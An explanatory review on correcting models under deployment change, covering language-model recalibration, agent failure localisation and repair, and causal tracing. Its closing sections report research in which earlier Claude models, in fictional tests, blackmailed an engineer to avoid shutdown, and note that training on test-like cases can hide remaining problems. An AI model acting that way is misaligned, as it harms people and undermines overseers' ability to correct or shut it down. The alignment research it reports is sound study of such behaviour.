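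Most of these comparisons involve a single shift from a source to a target. But a hospital may replace its analyser one year and its record system the next, so each correction becomes the starting point for another. Refitting the intercept every year from 50 new labels adds about 0.01 to the expected log loss each time, even when nothing has changed. Pooling five years of labels would reduce this to 0.002 but slow the response to a real change. The clinical updating studies follow models over several years, though usually with far more labels.

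None of the real tables in these benchmarks comes with a verified causal graph, so nobody can count how many mechanisms changed. The light tunnel used by Ha and Chen has known mechanisms, but researchers chose the changes. A change in P(Y | X) may come from one mechanism or from dozens. Proficiency in English accounted for about four fifths of the fall in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico, which looks like a sparse shift. But the income experiment on random dense shift also used US census data, including data from both places. To count the changed mechanisms, a benchmark would need records of what people actually changed, such as the date a laboratory replaced its analyser.

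## Can language models and agents be corrected this way?

Suppose hospital B uses a general-purpose language model to read discharge letters and decide which patients need a follow-up call. The input is the whole letter rather than a short list of variables such as age and sodium, so the model has no coefficient for the laboratory's analyser, and nobody has a causal graph of everything that shapes a letter. The hospital may also have access to the model only through a company's interface, which returns text and sometimes probabilities, but not the weights. However, the hospital can rewrite the instructions or put a few labelled letters in the prompt, which it cannot do with a logistic regression.

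Labelled examples in the prompt can also bias the answers, such as towards whichever answer came last. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) corrects this bias by replacing the real input with a meaningless one, such as "N/A", and recording the probability of each possible answer. It then divides the probabilities for real inputs by these values and rescales them to add up to 1. If "N/A" gets a "yes" with probability 70%, a real input's "yes" probability of 60% drops to 39%. The correction shifts the log-odds of "yes" down by 0.85 for every input, and it needs no labels beyond those in the prompt.

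The table shows the accuracy of a model with 175 billion parameters before and after this correction.

| Labelled examples in the prompt | News topics (AGNews) | Types of question (TREC) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9% → 73.9% | 47.4% → 57.4% |
| 1 | 62.1% → 77.1% | 57.7% → 75.7% |
| 4 | 61.0% → 85.9% | 60.2% → 69.7% |
| 8 | 79.1% → 84.3% | 45.6% → 66.9% |

More labels did not always help. On TREC, uncorrected accuracy was lower with eight examples than with four. Accuracy also depended on which examples were chosen. With four examples on AGNews, the standard deviation was 10.9 points before the correction and 1.3 after it. The model dates from 2020, and the effect may be much smaller in current models.

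### Recalibrating confidence for a new subject

If the interface returns probabilities, the hospital can use the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence. Otherwise, it can ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Platt scaling can adjust any of these scores, but its slope is hard to estimate precisely from a few labels. With 20 labels, the calibration slope for the risk model used earlier to illustrate sampling error would have a standard error of about 0.6.

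Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found a way to use examples from a new subject without labelling them. They first showed that LLaMA-65B, an open-weight model, was fairly well calibrated on average over the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, but worse on most of the individual subjects. Overconfidence in some subjects cancelled underconfidence in others. Their method trains a second, smaller language model to predict the miscalibration:

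1. Mix labelled questions from known subjects in random proportions, to make 20,000 different mixtures.
2. For each mixture, calculate how often the large model's answers are right above each level of confidence.
3. Train the smaller model to predict this curve from 20 questions drawn from the mixture, without their answers.
4. Give the smaller model 20 unlabelled questions from a new mixture, and use its curve to adjust the large model's confidence.

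The curve gives the accuracy of answers above a confidence threshold, which is easy to convert into the accuracy within a confidence range. Suppose 60 answers have confidence above 80% and their accuracy on the curve is 90%, so 54 are right. If 40 of these have confidence above 90%, with an accuracy of 95%, then 38 of the 40 are right. The other 20 answers include 16 right ones, so their confidence is corrected to 80%.

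The next table gives the expected calibration error on new mixtures for MMLU and XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. PaLM 2 is a Google model.

| Correction | Target labels | MMLU, PaLM 2 | MMLU, LLaMA-65B | XNLI, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.063 | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| One temperature for all subjects | 0 | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.057 |
| Temperature fitted to 20 labelled questions | 20 | 0.079 | 0.120 | 0.094 |
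| Predicted curve | 0 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.045 |

Temperature scaling with 20 labels did worse than no correction. However, Li and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised expected calibration error on those 20 questions, and this measure is mostly noise in so small a sample. Minimising log loss, with a penalty for moving far from a temperature of 1, would have been a stronger baseline.

The predicted curve assumes, much as covariate shift does, that the large model is as reliable on a given kind of question as it was in the training data. Most of the test mixtures drew on the same subjects as the training mixtures. In a harder test on XNLI, the researchers held out ten domains and looked for a confidence threshold above which 90% of answers would be right. They found one in 74% of mixtures using the predicted curve, compared with 43% using a curve drawn from 20 labelled examples. But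 if the company behind the interface replaces its model, the old curves may be wrong, and Hospital B could not detect this from unlabelled questions. It would then need labels, perhaps to estimate a single shift to apply to the predicted curve.

### Moving an agent to new tools or users

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or a payment service. A harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. Replacing the model, the tools or the harness, or giving the agent to different users, can break something that used to work.

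In *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for moving an agent to a new setting. They use "calibration" to mean checking the agent against written requirements and adjusting it until it meets them, not adjusting probabilities. The organisation decides whether to preserve, transform or retire each requirement from the old setting, then adds any new ones.

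When a requirement is not met, the organisation diagnoses the failure before repairing it. It records the first step that went wrong, lists possible causes and tests one by changing it. For example, if a financial report puts a transaction in the wrong month, the organisation replays the run from just before that step, once with a new date rule and once unchanged. It needs to compare the two runs to tell whether the original rule was at fault.

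Liu and colleagues have not yet tested whether the full procedure improves agents. Their evidence comes from small audits, which mainly show how hard a few dozen results are to interpret:

- **Recognising intent.** A new model got 79 of 100 items right, compared with 75 for the old one. It gained seven items and lost three, so the 95% interval for the difference is about 4 ± 6 points. A revised prompt then repaired two errors and introduced one.
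- **Financial questions.** Over 300 attempts, one repair fixed eight failures and caused ten.
- **Online shopping.** A usage quota interrupted 132 of 171 attempts. The agent succeeded in 16% of all attempts but in 69% of those that ran, so most of the apparent failure had nothing to do with the model.

Chance is a larger problem for agents than for a logistic regression, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. In a comparison of coding agents on hard tasks, cited by Liu and colleagues, changing the harness turned a pass into a failure, or the reverse, a median of 13% of the time. Rerunning the same agent unchanged did so just as often.

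### Do tools provide the missing modules?

An agent's tools are more like separate mechanisms than a network's layers are. For example, a payment service and a shipping service are different programs, and engineers can replace one without changing the other. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) uses this structure to predict the effects of an agent's actions. The system records what happens in other modules after each action, keeps the links that pass its checks, and combines them with a separate model of each module.

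Logs of past behaviour are not enough for such predictions if something unrecorded influences both the action and the result. Suppose half of a shop's orders are late, and customers cancel 30% of late orders and 10% of the others. An agent contacts the courier about 80% of late orders and 20% of the others, but this has no effect on cancellations. The log does not record lateness, and it shows that customers cancelled 26% of orders after contact and 14% without it. A model trained on the log would predict a 26% cancellation rate if the agent contacted the courier about every order, but the true rate would stay at 20%. Song and Cai prove that more data of the same kind cannot remove this error, and that it can grow or shrink as it passes through later modules.

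They also calculate how many trials it takes to find all the real links. If there are L of them and each trial reveals a given link with probability at least p, then ln(L/δ)/p trials per link keep the chance of missing any to at most δ. With ten links, p at 0.4 and δ at 0.05, that is 14 trials per link. But this result covers only missed links. The theorem's rule accepts a link after one successful trial, so a coincidence that passes the checks would create a false link, and more trials would make that more likely.

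### Where does an agent's error begin?

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. The error began before the marked step in 37 of them, at that step in 40 and after it in 11. When it began earlier, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and an agent merely acted on it at the marked step. The median starting point of the error was 18% of the way through the run.

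In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Some agents noticed a problem and changed their next action, but no response fully removed the false belief behind the problem. Wang and colleagues judge that returning the agent to its state just before the error began would have been enough to correct it in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated the error.

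These origins are also judgments, which a language model made by reading the transcripts. Nobody reran the agents to see whether a different step would have made the task succeed.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did rerun them. They restored the computer to its state after a given step of a failed run, let the agent continue many times, and counted how often it succeeded. The result is an estimate of

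V(hₜ) = the probability of success when the agent continues from step t

and the damage done at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). If the chance of success is 60% at the start, 55% after step 9, 10% after step 10 and zero at the end, step 10 accounts for 45 of the 60 points lost. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if a single step accounts for at least half of the loss, and erosion if none does.

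One study classified two agents' failed attempts to fix software bugs as cliffs, where a single step explained most of the loss, or erosion, where no single step did. The first agent had 17 cliffs and 30 cases of erosion, and the second had 20 and 40. About two thirds of the failures were therefore erosion. They resemble a dense shift, which has no single mechanism to replace.

Reading the transcript was a poor way to find the step that most reduced the agent's chance of success. Four language models tried to name the first mistake in the first agent's failures, and only 7 of their 188 answers matched that step. At 64 of the 95 labelled steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the chance of success did not fall at all. This makes Wang and colleagues' figure of 37 runs out of 88 hard to interpret, because the human labels and the model's labels may both miss the step where the agent lost the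 task.

The measured curves were more useful than a judge's labels. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting a run once a fresh attempt had become clearly better than continuing would raise expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge had labelled would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. But each curve took about 331 reruns, and in simulations even that many identified the exact step only 28% of the time. Software tests graded these reruns automatically, but a hospital whose doctors had to grade each one would run out of labels before finishing the curve for a single failure.

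### Repairing one step at a time

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) try to locate and repair the fault in one procedure. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The system inserts each one, recomputes the remaining steps and checks the final answer. It counts a step as responsible if at least one correction leads to success, and keeps the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

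The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. The table compares it with Self-Refine and Self-Reflection, two methods that revise the whole answer. Each percentage is a share of that method's own failed runs.

| Task | CausalFlow's failed runs | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 330 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 21.3% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 488 | 41.2% | 80.3% | 56.4% |
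| Difficult web searches (SealQA Hard) | 146 | 21.9% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Medical web searches (MedBrowseComp) | 335 | 44.5% | 3.8% | 6.7% |

Revising the whole answer worked much better for programs, where tests immediately show whether a new version is right. In mathematics, CausalFlow's repairs only recovered the accuracy lost to its strict format for recording steps. The format had lowered initial accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 88.1% for a plain answer, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1%.

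The comparison also favours CausalFlow because its repair prompt contains the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. The published prompts for the other two methods do not include the answer. When Bonagiri and colleagues removed it from CausalFlow's prompt, the share of proposed corrections that worked fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard and from 65% to 59% on MedBrowseComp, but did not fall on the other two tasks. For every task except the programs, a language model predicted or graded the outcome of each repair. In a manual check of the two web-search tasks, 9% and 14% of the repairs that could be judged were wrong.

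A successful correction does not prove that the corrected step caused the failure. Suppose a run has six steps and any change gives the agent a 10% chance of succeeding by luck. With three corrections per step, the agent gets 18 attempts, and at least one succeeds 85% of the time. Comparing each correction with the same number of unchanged reruns would show how much of the repair rate is luck.

CausalFlow repairs a run but does not change the agent, so the agent can fail in the same way on the next task. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest training agents on pairs of wrong and corrected steps, but have not tested this.

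### Does an error have a location inside the network?

If the weights are available, engineers can look for the fault inside the model. Causal tracing, one way to locate a fact, starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". Researchers add noise to the words "Space Needle" until the model no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the original signal at one layer. If the answer returns, they conclude that this layer carries the fact.

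*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that such results do not show where to change a fact. The strength of the tracing result at a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would work, and edits at other layers could work as well or better. For one variant of the editing task, tracing had some relation to success, but knowing which layer the researchers had edited was a far better predictor. Many earlier studies had checked a location by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed, but the paper points out that a successful edit does not show that the location was necessary or the best choice.

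This can happen with the analyser that reads 20% too high. In a linear model, hospital B can divide either each reading or the reading's coefficient by 1.2. Both repairs give the same predictions, but only the first corrects the fault where it occurs. If other parts of the model also use the reading, changing one coefficient would leave them wrong. A hospital that only wants better predictions can choose where to edit by testing several places on held-out labels, as in surgical fine-tuning.

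Developers may also be able to choose, before training, where a model stores certain knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a way to isolate dual-use knowledge, which can serve harmful as well as useful purposes, in separate modules of a language model that developers can switch on or off. This would give developers a specific part of the model for each kind of knowledge they chose to separate before training, but not for an unexpected error in an ordinary model.

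### How far does a narrow correction carry?

A correction can fix an error in the cases that revealed it but leave the same error in others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In tests using fictional scenarios, earlier versions sometimes took harmful actions to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on three such tests after different kinds of further training. A token is a word or part of a word.

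| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations that advise users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations looked much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the model had no tools. Yet training on them produced the same reduction with 1/28 of the data, and the resulting model did best on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. They consider such training risky because it makes a known test less likely to reveal a remaining problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic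 trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

The explanations in the training data seem to matter more than the actions. As the last step in preparing the advice conversations, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not resemble the tests.

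These corrections relied on a written standard and a large volume of text rather than a few labels. Three million tokens is roughly two million words, and the researchers could produce that much only because language models wrote most of it. People supplied the standard instead of labelling thousands of cases. Hospital B could try the same approach by writing down why some patients need a follow-up call and generating practice letters from that explanation. It would then save its real labels for testing, preferably on letters from departments not involved in the correction.

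It is also unclear how long such corrections last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents survived a further stage of training, but that stage was also meant to make the model less harmful. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that developed fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour, but does not test whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.
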